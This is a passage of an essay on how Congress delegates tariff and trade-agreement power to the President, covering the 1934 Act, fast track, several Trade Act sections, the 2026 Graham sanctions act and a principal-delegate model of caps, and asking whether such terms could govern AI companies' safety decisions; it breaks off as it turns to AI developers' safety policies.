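# How Congress Delegates Trade Power, and Whether Expiry and Reporting Rules Could Govern AI Safety Decisions

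## Why Congress gave trade powers to the President

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. The importer pays it at the border, either as a percentage of the goods' value (an ad valorem duty) or as a fixed sum per pound, yard or gallon (a specific duty). Governments use tariffs to raise revenue and to protect domestic producers, who can charge more when foreign rivals must add the tax to their prices. In the United States, Congress has the power to set tariffs. Since 1934 it has delegated large parts of that power to the President, usually with conditions, such as a limit on how far rates can change or a date when the delegated power expires.

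### What belongs to Congress and what to the President

Under Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution, it is Congress that may impose taxes, including duties on imports, and "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". The text gives the President no specific power over trade. *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists two powers the President does have. The President can make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and has a less defined authority to speak and negotiate for the country, which the Supreme Court has treated as inherent in the office. The Court has been wary of stretching that authority. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it said that in foreign as in domestic affairs it is "the Legislative Branch, not the Executive Branch, that makes the law", and gave the easing of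 trade restrictions as an example of a step that needs the Senate or the whole Congress.

The justices returned to the subject on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, and held that an emergency-powers statute did not authorise the President to impose tariffs. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the tariffs included a 10% baseline rate on imports from all trading partners. Chief Justice Roberts, quoting James Madison, wrote that the Framers gave Congress "alone" access to "the pockets of the people", in a passage that the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces in *Tariffs*.

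A trade agreement therefore needs both branches, because the President can promise another government a lower tariff but cannot enact it without Congress, which is in no position to negotiate. The usual solution is a congressional-executive agreement, which the President negotiates and both houses approve by ordinary legislation, either in advance or afterwards. In 1934 Congress chose to approve agreements in advance, and in 1974 it chose to approve a different kind of agreement afterwards.

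### The tariff of 1930 and the Act of 1934

From the Civil War to 1930, Congress wrote the tariff itself, product by product. Frieden and Lake (2026) describe the process in *The New Political Economy of U.S. Trade*. Producers petitioned the House Ways and Means Committee, the committee drew up a schedule, and members added amendments from the floor for firms that thought they had received too little. The Senate then did much the same. Members also traded votes, a practice known as logrolling, supporting a duty on wool, for example, in return for support for a duty on steel. The gain from a duty on wool goes to a few producers who know exactly what it is worth to them, while the cost is spread in small amounts across everyone who buys a coat. Few buyers joined the producers at the hearings.

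The last major bill of this kind was the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which began as help for farmers and ended as an overhaul of the entire tariff. Irwin (1998), in *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements*, counts 1,131 witnesses before Ways and Means over 43 days, and 11,200 pages of testimony. The bill took 18 months to pass, and 1,028 economists petitioned the President not to sign it. The Act raised tariffs somewhat less than its reputation suggests. On the imports of 1928, the new rates would have raised the average duty from 34.6% to 42.5%, a smaller increase than in 1922, and Irwin thinks the Act almost surely did not cause the Great Depression. Falling prices then raised the effective tariff by more than Congress had. About two-thirds of dutiable imports carried specific duties, such as a fixed number of cents per pound, which become a larger share of the price as goods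 get cheaper. By 1932 the average duty was 59%. Other countries had meanwhile raised their own barriers, some in retaliation but more, in Irwin's reading, for domestic reasons.

Congress had made half-hearted attempts to delegate this power before. The Tariff Act of 1897 invited the President to negotiate tariff cuts of up to 20%, and Congress promised to consider the resulting agreements without amendment. The executive negotiated eleven agreements, but opponents kept all of them from a vote. In 1922 Congress let the President raise or lower a tariff rate by up to 50% to equalise production costs at home and abroad, after an investigation by the Tariff Commission, a fact-finding agency. Over the next seven years Presidents raised the duty in 33 of 38 cases. The reductions covered minor goods, such as live bobwhite quails and paintbrush handles.

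The Democrats who took power in 1933 wanted lower tariffs, which they had usually cut by statute. With unemployment so high, they could not find the votes for a one-sided cut, and repealing Smoot-Hawley would not have lowered foreign barriers. In March 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt instead asked Congress for authority to cut American tariffs in exchange for foreign cuts. The committee heard 17 witnesses over five days, compared with 1,131 witnesses in 1929, and the three-page Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act was law by June.

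*An Act To amend the Tariff Act of 1930* (1934) let the President act after finding "as a fact" that existing American or foreign duties or restrictions were unduly burdening the country's foreign trade. The President could then sign agreements and proclaim new rates up to 50% above or below the old ones. Congress gave up its vote on individual agreements.

Roosevelt had proposed no time limit on this authority, but the House added one of three years. Such a provision, called a sunset clause, ends a grant of power on a set date unless Congress renews it. Irwin explains that the amendment mattered so much because the President's authority would now lapse if Congress did nothing. Without it, a Congress that wanted the power back would have had to repeal the Act over a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses.

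The House's expiry clause would have ended every provision of the Act after three years. In its report *Reciprocal Trade Agreements* (1934), the Senate Finance Committee pointed out that agreements signed in the meantime might still be running then, but the provisions supporting them, including equal treatment of other countries' goods, would have ended. The senators rewrote the clause so that only the President's authority to enter into new agreements would end. Such a clause can be called a lapse rule, a rule on what stops and what continues if nobody renews the authority. The senators also required public notice before any agreement, so that producers could present their views, and told the President to seek advice from the Tariff Commission and three departments.

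The Act changed who made trade policy much more than it changed tariff rates. By 1940 the United States had agreements with 21 nations, which accounted for over 60% of its trade, and by 1954 the average tariff had fallen to 12%. Irwin attributes only about 29% of that fall to negotiated cuts, because inflation was also lowering the effective rate of specific duties, just as deflation had earlier raised it.

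### Non-tariff rules and fast track

Congress can approve tariff cuts in advance because it can set a numerical limit, such as a cut of up to half, and know roughly what it has allowed. By the 1960s negotiators were turning to non-tariff barriers, such as health standards, customs procedures, safety certification and government purchasing rules. An agreement on these may require changes to American statutes, and Congress cannot use a percentage cap to limit future changes to a health standard. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019) that preapproval was no longer an option for such agreements.

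Leaving approval until after negotiations also creates a problem, because the implementing bill, which changes domestic law to match the agreement, can be amended like any other bill, and one amendment can undo a concession that took years to win. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress therefore limited itself with a procedure that became known as fast track. If the President pursues objectives set by Congress, and notifies and consults Congress during negotiations, the implementing bill is guaranteed to reach the floor, where it gets limited debate and a single majority vote with no amendments. Congress renamed the procedure Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) in 2002.

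Presidents could always negotiate trade agreements, so in one sense fast track gives them nothing new. Under fast track, Congress promises to vote on the agreements they submit, but the promise is fairly weak. Each chamber keeps its constitutional right to change its rules, so the Congressional Research Service doubts in *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) that any statute could guarantee a vote. Even so, as of that report, Congress had approved every agreement that Presidents submitted under fast track.

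### Principals and delegates

Political scientists treat arrangements like these as a relation between a principal, the body that holds a power and lends it out, and a delegate, the person or body that uses it. The relation has two recurring problems, hidden information and differing aims. A trade negotiator, for example, knows what the other side would have settled for, while Congress learns of it mainly from the negotiator, who may want a different outcome. Either problem alone is manageable, because a delegate who shares the principal's aims can know more without doing harm, and a principal who sees everything can correct a wayward delegate or take the power back. When both are present, the principal cannot tell whether a disappointing result came from bad luck or from a delegate who was not really trying.

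American trade law provides a large example of Congress and a President having different aims. The Congress of 1934, and later ones that added to the President's powers, assumed that Presidents would favour freer trade more than legislators did. Frieden and Lake describe this assumption as "baked into" the laws, which left the executive wide discretion. Congress wrote few safeguards against a President who wanted high tariffs because it did not expect one. Donald Trump, by their account the first overt protectionist in the office for a hundred years, used that discretion from 2025 to raise tariffs on nearly all trading partners.

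### Explanations of the choice to delegate

The need for expertise is probably the weakest explanation for why Congress accepted this risk in 1934, though it is the most obvious one. Tariff schedules had grown long and technical, and business groups such as the Chamber of Commerce wanted to "take the tariff out of politics", but Congress kept resisting delegation to experts. Anyone who advises on how high a tariff should be needs a criterion for what is too high. The parties disagreed about that criterion, and each feared that the other would pack an expert agency with its own people. Irwin concludes that before the Depression Congress never seriously considered handing its tariff-making to another agency. The 1934 Act did oblige the President to seek advice, but this was a condition of the grant and hardly a reason for it.

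The administration argued that the President needed trade powers to negotiate quickly and credibly. Roosevelt (1934), in his *Speech to Congress on Foreign Trade*, asked for the means of "rapid and decisive negotiation" and warned that a promise without prompt effect is a poor inducement in a commercial bargain. The House committee supported him with a survey of other trading countries, which found that in most of them the executive settled the reductions and parliament's approval was close to a formality. The earlier record supports the point about credibility. Foreign governments were reluctant to bargain with a President who could not commit Congress, and the country had concluded just three major trade agreements between the 1850s and 1934. But credibility mattered only to those who wanted agreements, and House Republicans, who had heard the same argument, voted 111 to 4 against the Act.

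A better-known explanation is that Congress delegated to escape pressure from local lobbies. Lohmann and O'Halloran (1994) formalized it in *Divided government and U.S. trade policy*. In their model, each legislator seeks protection for industries at home, and most of the cost falls on other districts, so when legislators trade votes they end up with more protection than any of them would have chosen. A President is elected by the whole country and has reason to count the costs everywhere, so legislators can all do better by delegating. If the President belongs to the other party, the majority still delegates but insists on an up-or-down vote on the result, which forces the President to offer more protection. The Congressional Research Service presents fast track's vote without amendment as a help to negotiators. On this theory, the vote also constrains the President, and a Democratic Congress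 imposed it on a Republican administration in 1974.

The voting record doesn't fit the lobbying explanation well. If legislators had learned from the logroll of 1930, those who voted for Smoot-Hawley should have changed their position by 1934. Hiscox (1999), in *The Magic Bullet?*, reports from Karen Schnietz's research that of 225 House members who voted on both bills, 9 moved towards freer trade. (Irwin, using the same research, gives 6 of 178.) Instead, the balance of parties in Congress had changed. Smoot-Hawley also lacked the near-unanimity one would expect of a universal logroll; the Senate divided 49 to 47. Hiscox calls the idea that Presidents naturally favour free trade "hopelessly ahistorical", given the long line of Republican Presidents who campaigned for high tariffs. Nzelibe (2016), in *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution*, also denies that Congress delegated power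 to rise above interest groups. The theory about party control has exceptions too. In 1951 a Democratic Congress tightened the terms for a Democratic President, and in 1955 another gave a Republican President three full years of authority.

Legislators may also delegate to avoid blame. A member who votes to give the President general trade authority has not voted to expose any particular factory to imports, and can join the protest when the President does. I. M. Destler's *American Trade Politics* is the standard account of how delegating trade power protects Congress itself. This explanation is consistent with what happened in 1934, when interest groups barely took part because nobody knew which tariffs would fall. The party split is harder to explain this way, because Republicans had as much blame to avoid as Democrats.

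In *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy*, Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast (1997) argue that Democrats wanted low tariffs that would outlast their majority, and that requiring reciprocal cuts mattered more to this goal than transferring power to the President. A one-sided tariff cut can go only as far as the median legislator, whose vote decides, will tolerate. If other countries cut their tariffs in return, exporters in that legislator's district gain, so the legislator accepts a lower American tariff than before. Reversal also becomes harder, because raising the tariff again forfeits the foreign concession. As trade grows, exporters gain political weight and firms that compete with imports lose it, so low tariffs increase support for keeping them low. In House votes of 1953 and 1962, they found that members from districts with more exports were more likely to vote for freer trade.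 The effect varied a great deal by region, and among Republicans in 1953 it was far larger in the West than in the Northeast.

Hiscox accepts much of this as an account of 1934, when the Act was, in his phrase, a "one-way bet" for Democrats, but he disputes that it explains why the system survived. Republicans promised repeal in their 1936 platform, and the Democrats had no grounds for expecting a future Republican President to protect their work. Industries facing imports also kept fighting for quotas and other exceptions, and often got them. The biggest problem for the theory is that the parties switched sides. House Democrats supported the 1934 Act by 279 to 12 and opposed the Trade Act of 1974 by 124 to 115, while House Republicans opposed the first by 111 to 4 and supported the second by 163 to 19. If freer trade created its own supporters, both parties should have moved in the same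 direction. Hiscox attributes the system's survival to the Second World War, which crippled foreign competitors and set off an export boom just before Republicans regained Congress in the 1946 elections, and then to slow changes in which regions and industries each party represented.

Some evidence supports a middle position. *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization, 1934-1945*, a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that Republicans changed little in ideology but became more sensitive to export interests, possibly because of how the 1934 Act was structured. Reciprocity therefore deserves some of the credit. Still, Hiscox seems to have the stronger argument about why the grant survived, at least once the record extends past 1962. It lasted because enough legislators wanted it whenever it came up for renewal, which the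 drafters of 1934 could not have arranged.

The board of a company that develops advanced AI models is in a comparable position. It has the final say over what the company trains and releases, but its directors cannot judge every model themselves, so they delegate that judgement to a safety body, which may be an officer, a committee, a trust or an outside evaluator. The people making the judgement will often know more about a model than the directors do, and some may want a different outcome, for example because a launch date depends on it. Could a board delegate this judgement and still keep control of it by using the conditions that Congress has tried on Presidents, such as expiry dates and reporting duties?

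## The terms of each tariff and trade-agreement power

A trade grant is the text that lends a trade power and states its limits, and it usually has five parts. The trigger is a fact that must hold before the delegate can act, such as a surge of imports that is hurting an industry. The finding is a formal decision that this fact holds, and the grant names who must make it. The cap limits how far the delegate can go, and the duration limits how long the action lasts. The report is an account to Congress of what the delegate did and why.

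### Five grants compared

Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 has all five parts in a fairly strict form. It lets the President temporarily protect an industry from imports, even fairly traded ones, to give domestic firms time to adjust. The trigger is a rise in imports that is a "substantial cause of serious injury" to the industry, or of the threat of such injury. The statute defines a substantial cause as one that is important and no less important than any other. The United States International Trade Commission, the successor to the Tariff Commission, makes the finding. The President may then raise the duty by up to 50 percentage points for up to four years, or eight with extensions, and must lower the increase in steps if it lasts more than a year. President Trump used Section 201 against large washing machines in 2018. The extra duty on imports above a quota was 50% in the first year,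 the most the law allows, then 45% and then 40%.

Congress wrote Section 122 of the same Act for a payments crisis, three years after President Nixon had put a 10% surcharge on imports to defend the dollar. The President can use it during a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit or a similar emergency, and decides whether that condition holds without an agency investigation. The surcharge is limited to 15% and 150 days, though Congress can extend the period by law. A President who decides against restrictions because they would harm the national interest must tell Congress immediately, but Section 122 places no such duty on a President who imposes them. The second Trump administration used the section for a global tariff that has since expired. A court found that tariff invalid, and the administration was appealing in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tariff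 Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026).

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 has a slower procedure but sets no maximum tariff and no end date. The Secretary of Commerce investigates for up to 270 days whether imports of an article "threaten to impair the national security". The President then has 90 days to agree or disagree and 15 more to act, and must send Congress written reasons within 30 days of deciding. The section also requires both officials to consider the economic welfare of individual industries, so "national security" covers much more than weapons. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on steel under this section in 2018 and raised it to 50% in June 2025.

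Section 301 of the 1974 Act gives power to the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the official who runs trade negotiations, subject to any direction from the President. If a foreign government breaks a trade agreement, or does something "unjustifiable" that burdens American commerce, the USTR must normally act, and the response must match the value of the harm. If the conduct is only "unreasonable or discriminatory", the USTR may choose whether to act, and the response must be "appropriate", which sets no numerical limit. Hillman and Harrell (2026), two trade lawyers at Georgetown University, point out in *The Russia Sanctions Bill* that the administration used this discretionary power in the summer of 2026 for tariffs of 10% and 12.5% on countries that supply more than 99% of American imports. They take the modest rates as a sign that the administration thinks "appropriate" does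 impose some limit.

The last of the five grants is a power to cut tariffs. Under the Trade Promotion Authority law of 2015 (TPA-2015), Section 103(b) provided a fast-track vote in Congress for agreements that touched non-tariff rules. Section 103(a), which descended directly from the 1934 Act, let the President sign an agreement about tariffs alone and put it into effect by proclamation, without a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Address Tariff Barriers in Trade Agreements* (2025) traces the limits on tariff changes through each version of this power. The 1962 Act kept the 50% limit of 1934 but let the President abolish any duty that was already below 5%. The 1974 Act allowed cuts of 60% and increases of only 20%. From 1988, Congress returned to cuts of 50% and restricted increases further, so a power that had once allowed the President to move tariffs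 both ways was now mostly a power to lower them.

Presidents have used the proclamation power by itself for small agreements. A 2020 agreement with the European Union covered 11 tariff lines, including cigarette lighters and crystal glassware. A 2019 agreement with Japan was larger, covering 241 lines, and also changed the American quota for Japanese beef. Some members of Congress doubted that the power to cut rates included the power to alter quotas and write rules of origin, which decide what country a product counts as coming from. The percentage cap did not settle the question, because it applies only to rates.

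| Grant | Trigger | Who makes the finding | Cap | Duration | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122 (1974) | Serious balance-of-payments deficit or similar emergency | President | 15% | 150 days unless Congress extends it by law | None for acting; immediate notice of a decision not to act |
| Section 201 (1974) | Rising imports are a substantial cause of serious injury to an industry | International Trade Commission | 50 points above the existing rate | 4 years, 8 with extensions | Action and reasons, including any departure from the Commission's advice |
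| Section 232 (1962) | Imports threaten to impair national security | Secretary of Commerce; the President must agree | None | None | Written reasons within 30 days of the decision |
| Section 301 (1974) | Foreign government breaks an agreement or burdens US commerce unfairly | USTR | Value of the harm in mandatory cases; otherwise "appropriate" | 4 years, longer if an industry that benefits asks | Regular reports on cases |
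| TPA-2015, Section 103(a) | Existing duties unduly burden US foreign trade | President | Cuts of 50%; no limit on duties of 5% or less | Agreements made before 1 July 2021 | Notice of the intention to sign |

Section 122 and, roughly, Section 201 follow the pattern one might expect, with a tight cap where the President makes the finding alone and a looser one where somebody else checks the facts. Section 232 sets no limit on the size or length of the tariff, even though a member of the President's own cabinet makes the finding and the trigger can be read broadly. The most likely explanation is, again, that Congress was not expecting a protectionist President.

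### The International Trade Commission

Section 201 limits the President's power by leaving the injury finding to the Commission. The law provides for six commissioners with nine-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but the White House cannot revise the Commission's budget request before it goes to Congress. In a Section 201 case, the Commission usually has 120 days to decide whether imports are causing serious injury, and it holds public hearings at which importers and foreign producers can argue against the industry that wants protection. If a majority finds no injury, the President cannot use the section.

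If the Commission does find injury, it recommends a remedy, but the President can choose another remedy or none. A President who departs from the recommendation has to explain why, and Congress may then pass a disapproval resolution, which cancels an executive action and needs the President's signature or a veto override. In a Section 201 case, the resolution puts the Commission's remedy into force, so Congress can object to the President's choice without drafting its own tariff.

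When the commissioners divide equally on the finding, the law lets the President treat either side's view as the Commission's. In the 2002 steel case, the commissioners split three to three on tin mill products, and President George W. Bush adopted the view of those who had found injury. The even number of seats keeps either party from a majority, but it also gives the President, who holds the delegated power, the deciding vote in a tie.

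Of the five grants in the table, only Section 201 gives the Commission this power to stop the President. In trade negotiations, the Commission estimates the economic effects of proposed tariff cuts and finished agreements, but its estimates are not binding. Under Sections 122, 232 and 301, it has no role in deciding whether the trigger is met. Presidents imposed no tariffs under Section 201 between the steel case and 2018, though how much the demanding finding contributed to that is hard to know. Still, a strict finding in one grant gives Congress only limited protection if the President can impose the same tariff more easily under another.

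### The intelligible principle

The Constitution requires very little of a grant of power. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), an importer challenged the 1922 law on equalising production costs after President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The importer argued that Congress had unlawfully given away its power to legislate. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate power if it lays down "an intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow. The difference in production costs was such a principle, though it was hard to measure.

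Few laws fail this test. The Court struck down two New Deal provisions in 1935 for giving the executive too little guidance, but in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) it said Section 232 easily passed. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a levy on telephone companies, the majority rejected the challengers' argument that a law delegating power to raise money must at least set a numerical ceiling.

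Caps can matter in court in another way. When the justices ruled on the emergency-powers tariffs in February 2026, they observed that Congress had delegated tariff powers "in explicit terms, and subject to strict limits" (quoted by Hillman and Harrell). A statute without such limits was therefore unlikely to grant tariff power at all. But this reasoning applies to interpreting old statutes. If Congress now says plainly that the President may set tariffs, the Constitution probably does not require it to set a maximum. Whether to include a cap therefore depends mostly on whether it would help Congress.

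### Why a cap helps

Economists have a standard way to analyze this kind of delegation. In a 1977 dissertation and a 1984 article, Bengt Holmström considered a principal who cannot pay the delegate to behave well and can only choose which decisions to allow. In 1991, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano worked out the best set of allowed decisions for a family of cases that includes the one here. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran applied the same kind of reasoning to Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999).

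Suppose the right policy is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The delegate knows the number, but the principal does not. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen policy and the right one, so large errors are much worse than small ones. The delegate always wants a policy 0.2 higher than the right one. In trade, the principal is Congress, and the delegate is a President who knows more about an industry and wants somewhat higher tariffs than Congress does.

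If the principal keeps the decision, the best guess is 0.5. The error then ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the average squared error, (0.5 − x)² for x from 0 to 1, is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the principal gives the delegate full discretion, the policy is always 0.2 too high. The loss is therefore 0.2² = 0.040, less than half the loss from guessing. The principal does better here by delegating to a biased expert, because the bias is small compared with the principal's own uncertainty.

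If the principal adds a cap of 0.8, the delegate still gets the policy it wants whenever the right policy is 0.6 or lower. That happens 60% of the time, with a squared error of 0.040 each time, which adds 0.6 × 0.040 = 0.024 to the average. In the other 40% of cases, the delegate wants more than 0.8 but gets 0.8. The right policy is then between 0.6 and 1, so the error is spread evenly from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low. The average squared error in these cases is 0.2²/3, or 0.0133, which adds 0.4 × 0.0133, or about 0.005. The total is 0.029, about a quarter less than without the cap.

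The cap helps because the delegate's knowledge is least valuable to the principal near the top of the range. When the delegate chooses the cap, the principal learns that the right policy is between 0.6 and 1, and the best guess in that range is 0.8, which is the cap itself. In general, if the delegate's bias is b, the best cap is 1 − b and the loss is b² − 4b³/3. Delegating without a cap beats guessing only when the bias is below about 0.29, while delegating with the best cap beats guessing for any bias below 0.5. A principal can therefore benefit from using a delegate who wants something quite different, if it can set the right limit.

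A cap set too low can leave the principal worse off than no cap. With a bias of 0.2, the loss is 0.040 with either no cap or a cap of 0.6, but it rises to 0.056 with a cap of 0.5, because the delegate can no longer respond when the facts call for a high number. Misjudging the delegate's bias can also increase the loss. If the principal sets a cap of 0.8 for a bias of 0.2 and the bias turns out to be 0.4, the loss is 0.088, slightly worse than if the principal had never delegated. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress roughly follows the formula, giving the executive less discretion when the President belongs to the other party.

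The right limit also depends on the direction of the bias. If the delegate wants a policy 0.2 *lower* than the right one, a cap of 0.8 never constrains it, and the loss stays at 0.040. The principal then needs a floor, at 0.2 in this example. A board that delegates the decision to release an AI model would likewise have to know whether the delegate tends to take too much risk or too little. It would also need a scale for the limit, which Congress already has because tariffs are set in percentages.

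### The Graham Act of 2026

In September 2026 Congress granted new tariff powers in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. Graham, a senator who died that July, had wanted to punish countries that help fund Russia's war in Ukraine by buying Russian oil and gas. Besides sanctions on Russian officials, banks and ships, the Act authorises "primary" tariffs on goods from Russia and "secondary" tariffs on goods from other countries that buy Russian energy or help Russia evade oil sanctions.

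The Senate put the text into an unrelated House bill about tax deductions for early-childhood educators, probably because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. The Senate passed the bill on 7 August by 86 votes to 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed it on 16 September by 262 to 159 (Mark, *Trump signs the Graham Russia Iran act*, 2026), and Trump signed it on 18 September (Xinhua, *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law*, 2026). Any House amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate, and the two days between the House vote and the signature left almost no time for that. The law should therefore have the same terms that the Congressional Research Service analysed after the Senate vote.

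#### What the grant contains

Under the primary tariffs, the President "shall" raise the duty on all Russian goods within 30 days of enactment, to a rate of up to 500%. Congress set no minimum rate and required no advance report. A 2022 ban already kept some of the listed goods, including Russian oil, out of the United States.

The ceiling for the secondary tariffs is 100%, on top of any other duty. Grosswald's *Senate Passes the Graham Sanctions Act 86 to 11* reports that an earlier version set this ceiling at 500% too, and that the sponsors lowered it to gather votes. A country is liable if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it was among the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or natural gas over the 12 months before enactment and "knowingly" made new purchases 30 days or more after enactment. The second is that it was among the "top 5" countries that facilitate evasion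 of Russian oil sanctions. A gas buyer is exempt if it took less than 15% of Russia's gas exports and has taken "significant steps" to reduce its imports.

These triggers leave much open to interpretation, even though they look numerical. Import volumes can in principle be measured, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear whether a country's purchases include those of private firms or only those of its government. The Act provides no measure for ranking the countries that help evasion, and it does not define "significant steps". The President must act by the 30th day, but a country becomes liable only through purchases made on or after the 30th day, so read literally, the two periods overlap by only one day.

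Every 180 days the USTR must again identify the five largest importers of Russian oil and the five largest of Russian gas, and impose duties on them. The Act does not make clear whether the duties end for a country that drops off the list. It requires no such review of the list of countries that facilitate evasion. The USTR can also adjust a country's rate "at any time", to any level above zero and up to 100%, if the country takes significant steps to buy more or less Russian energy.

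Which official Congress named for each step matters because courts review the President's decisions less strictly than the USTR's. A court can ask whether a USTR decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. In tariff cases, courts do not review a President's motives or findings of fact, and look only for serious departures from the statute. The President's opening round of tariffs may therefore be harder to challenge than the USTR's later adjustments.

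The President or the USTR must send several committees a written justification at least ten days before imposing or changing a secondary tariff. The justification must give the reasons for the rate and the method used to identify the country. The tariff provisions expire five years after enactment.

Under the Act, the President can terminate or waive a tariff. To terminate a secondary tariff, the President must certify that the country has stopped the conduct and has given reliable assurances about the future. To terminate a primary tariff, Russia must have signed a peace agreement that Ukraine's government accepts and must have ceased hostilities. Congress then has 30 days to consider a disapproval resolution before the termination takes effect. To waive a tariff, the President need only certify that the waiver is in the national interest and send Congress a report explaining why. Waivers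 involve no waiting period and no special procedure for a vote, so a President seems to have little reason to terminate a tariff instead.

#### The case against it

Hillman and Harrell argued in August that the tariff provisions were unlike anything else in the US Code. They mainly objected that the rate need not relate to the tariff's purpose. The mandatory branch of Section 301 ties a tariff to the harm done and Section 201 ties it to an industry's injury, but the new grant lets the President choose any rate up to 100% without relating it to Russian oil. They also objected that affected firms get no chance to comment, and that letting the President grant waivers to single countries or companies invites corruption. Congress has a procedure for objecting when the President ends a tariff but not when the President imposes one. If countries join the list every 180 days and none has to leave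 it, the tariffs might eventually cover most American imports.

Some of their criticism applies more to an earlier draft than to the law. Their brief links to the bill as senators introduced it in July, and its title calls the new authority "permanent", but the version that passed expires after five years. They also wrote that the USTR could change rates without advance notice, but the law requires a justification that sets out the method, ten days in advance. This only partly addresses their concern about transparency, because the justification goes to committees and importers still have no right to comment. Their objections to the choice of rate, the waiver and the one-sided disapproval procedure apply fully to the law. Whether the list would keep growing, as they fear, depends on how one reads the 180-day rule, and the Congressional Research Service considers both readings possible.

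In an article reported by Fortune (2026), Clark Packard and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the bill because the authority to impose tariffs would expire after five years but the bill did not say how long the tariffs would last. The Senate Finance Committee had closed the same gap in the 1934 Act. They also warned that the President could set a rate of 100% for one buyer of Russian energy and zero for another to gain leverage in disputes unrelated to Ukraine. Under the final text, a rate of zero would seem to require a waiver, but a waiver is so easy that their warning still mostly holds.

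The law firm Steptoe doubted that the tariffs would work and thought they would be less effective than cutting specific companies off from the dollar. It reasoned that, with Middle Eastern supplies blocked, losing Russian fuel might cost China and India more than a 100% tariff on their exports to the United States would.

#### The case for it

The sponsors presented the tariffs as narrow. A July summary from Senator Blumenthal's office, *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), calls them "targeted tariffs" meant to push the world's largest buyers of Russian energy to depend on it less. On the Senate floor, Richard Blumenthal, the leading Democratic sponsor, stressed that the tariffs reached only the five largest purchasers, and Katie Britt, a Republican, said that the authorities "expire and are not permanent". The sponsors argued that energy sales pay for the war, and that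 sanctions on Russia alone leave its customers free to keep buying. Tariffs might persuade those customers to give up cheap Russian oil to protect their access to the American market.

This is an argument for having a tariff, but a weaker argument for letting the President choose the rate. Congress could have written the rates and the countries into the law, or required the President to propose tariffs for a quick vote. The Congressional Research Service mentions both options. The sponsors could answer that a threat is more useful in bargaining if the President can adjust it quickly. Roosevelt made a similar argument in 1934. Blumenthal gave a more practical reason, that the choice was "between this bill or no bill" after months of negotiation over the tariff section with the White House and the USTR.

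Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, tested that with an amendment to remove the secondary tariffs but keep the sanctions and the tariffs on Russia itself. Paul called the bill an unconstitutional transfer of the taxing power. The amendment failed by 32 votes to 64, and Paul and Bill Cassidy were the only Republicans to vote for it. The roll calls in the Congressional Record also show that 21 of the 32 then voted for the whole bill with the secondary tariffs still in it, so they wanted the sanctions more than they disliked giving the President the tariff power. Epstein and O'Halloran would predict roughly this pattern, in which the President's party is willing to delegate and most of the resistance comes from the other party.

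One of the 21, Raphael Warnock of Georgia, had already obtained a promise from the USTR, Jamieson Greer. According to *Warnock Secures Key Victory*, from the senator's office, Greer committed in writing to the same limits on the tariff power that an amendment by Warnock and Cassidy would have imposed. The letter may well influence Greer, but it is his own commitment and isn't part of the statute, so a successor could probably abandon it without breaking the law.

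Legislators who delegate to avoid blame may have left themselves more exposed to it this time. DeLuca (2026), writing with two Cato colleagues in *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, argues that members could once truthfully tell voters that the President was responsible for the tariffs, but gave up this excuse when they voted for an explicit tariff power.

#### The waiver

The President used the waiver before the first tariff took effect. The New Indian Express' *Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act gives President Trump tariff authority* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had described it in September as something to apply in individual cases. On 16 October, two days before the 30-day deadline, Trump issued an order that waived both the duties on Russian goods and the penalties for buying Russian oil and gas. The Express Tribune's *Trump waives key Russia-related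 sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (2026) adds that the waiver will last until the President or top officials decide that "further action is appropriate". Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who had opposed the bill, said that the waiver "defies clear congressional intent". However, it complied with the text because Trump had sent Congress the certification that the Act requires.

Some Democrats who supported Ukraine had predicted this when the Senate voted. They warned that Trump might set the penalties aside during talks with Vladimir Putin, according to NOTUS's *Senate Passes Russia Sanctions Bill Championed By Lindsey Graham*.

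In the model's terms, Congress had two worries about delegating to the President. The first was that the President would use Russian oil as a pretext for high tariffs on everyone. The 100% ceiling protects only weakly against this, because a tariff far below 100% on everything from China or India would already do great damage to trade. The second was that the President would put too little pressure on Russia. A ceiling can't prevent that, so Congress needed a floor. The words "shall increase" act somewhat like a floor, but Congress set no minimum rate and let the President remove the obligation altogether with a certificate and a report.

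## Who decides on safety at AI companies

Congress delegated trade power through statutes, which courts can enforce and only another statute can change. AI developers assign authority over safety decisions mostly through company policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar documents. Under each of them, the people who may approve a model, those who hear about the approval, and those who can overrule it or rewrite the rules are often different.

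### Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer

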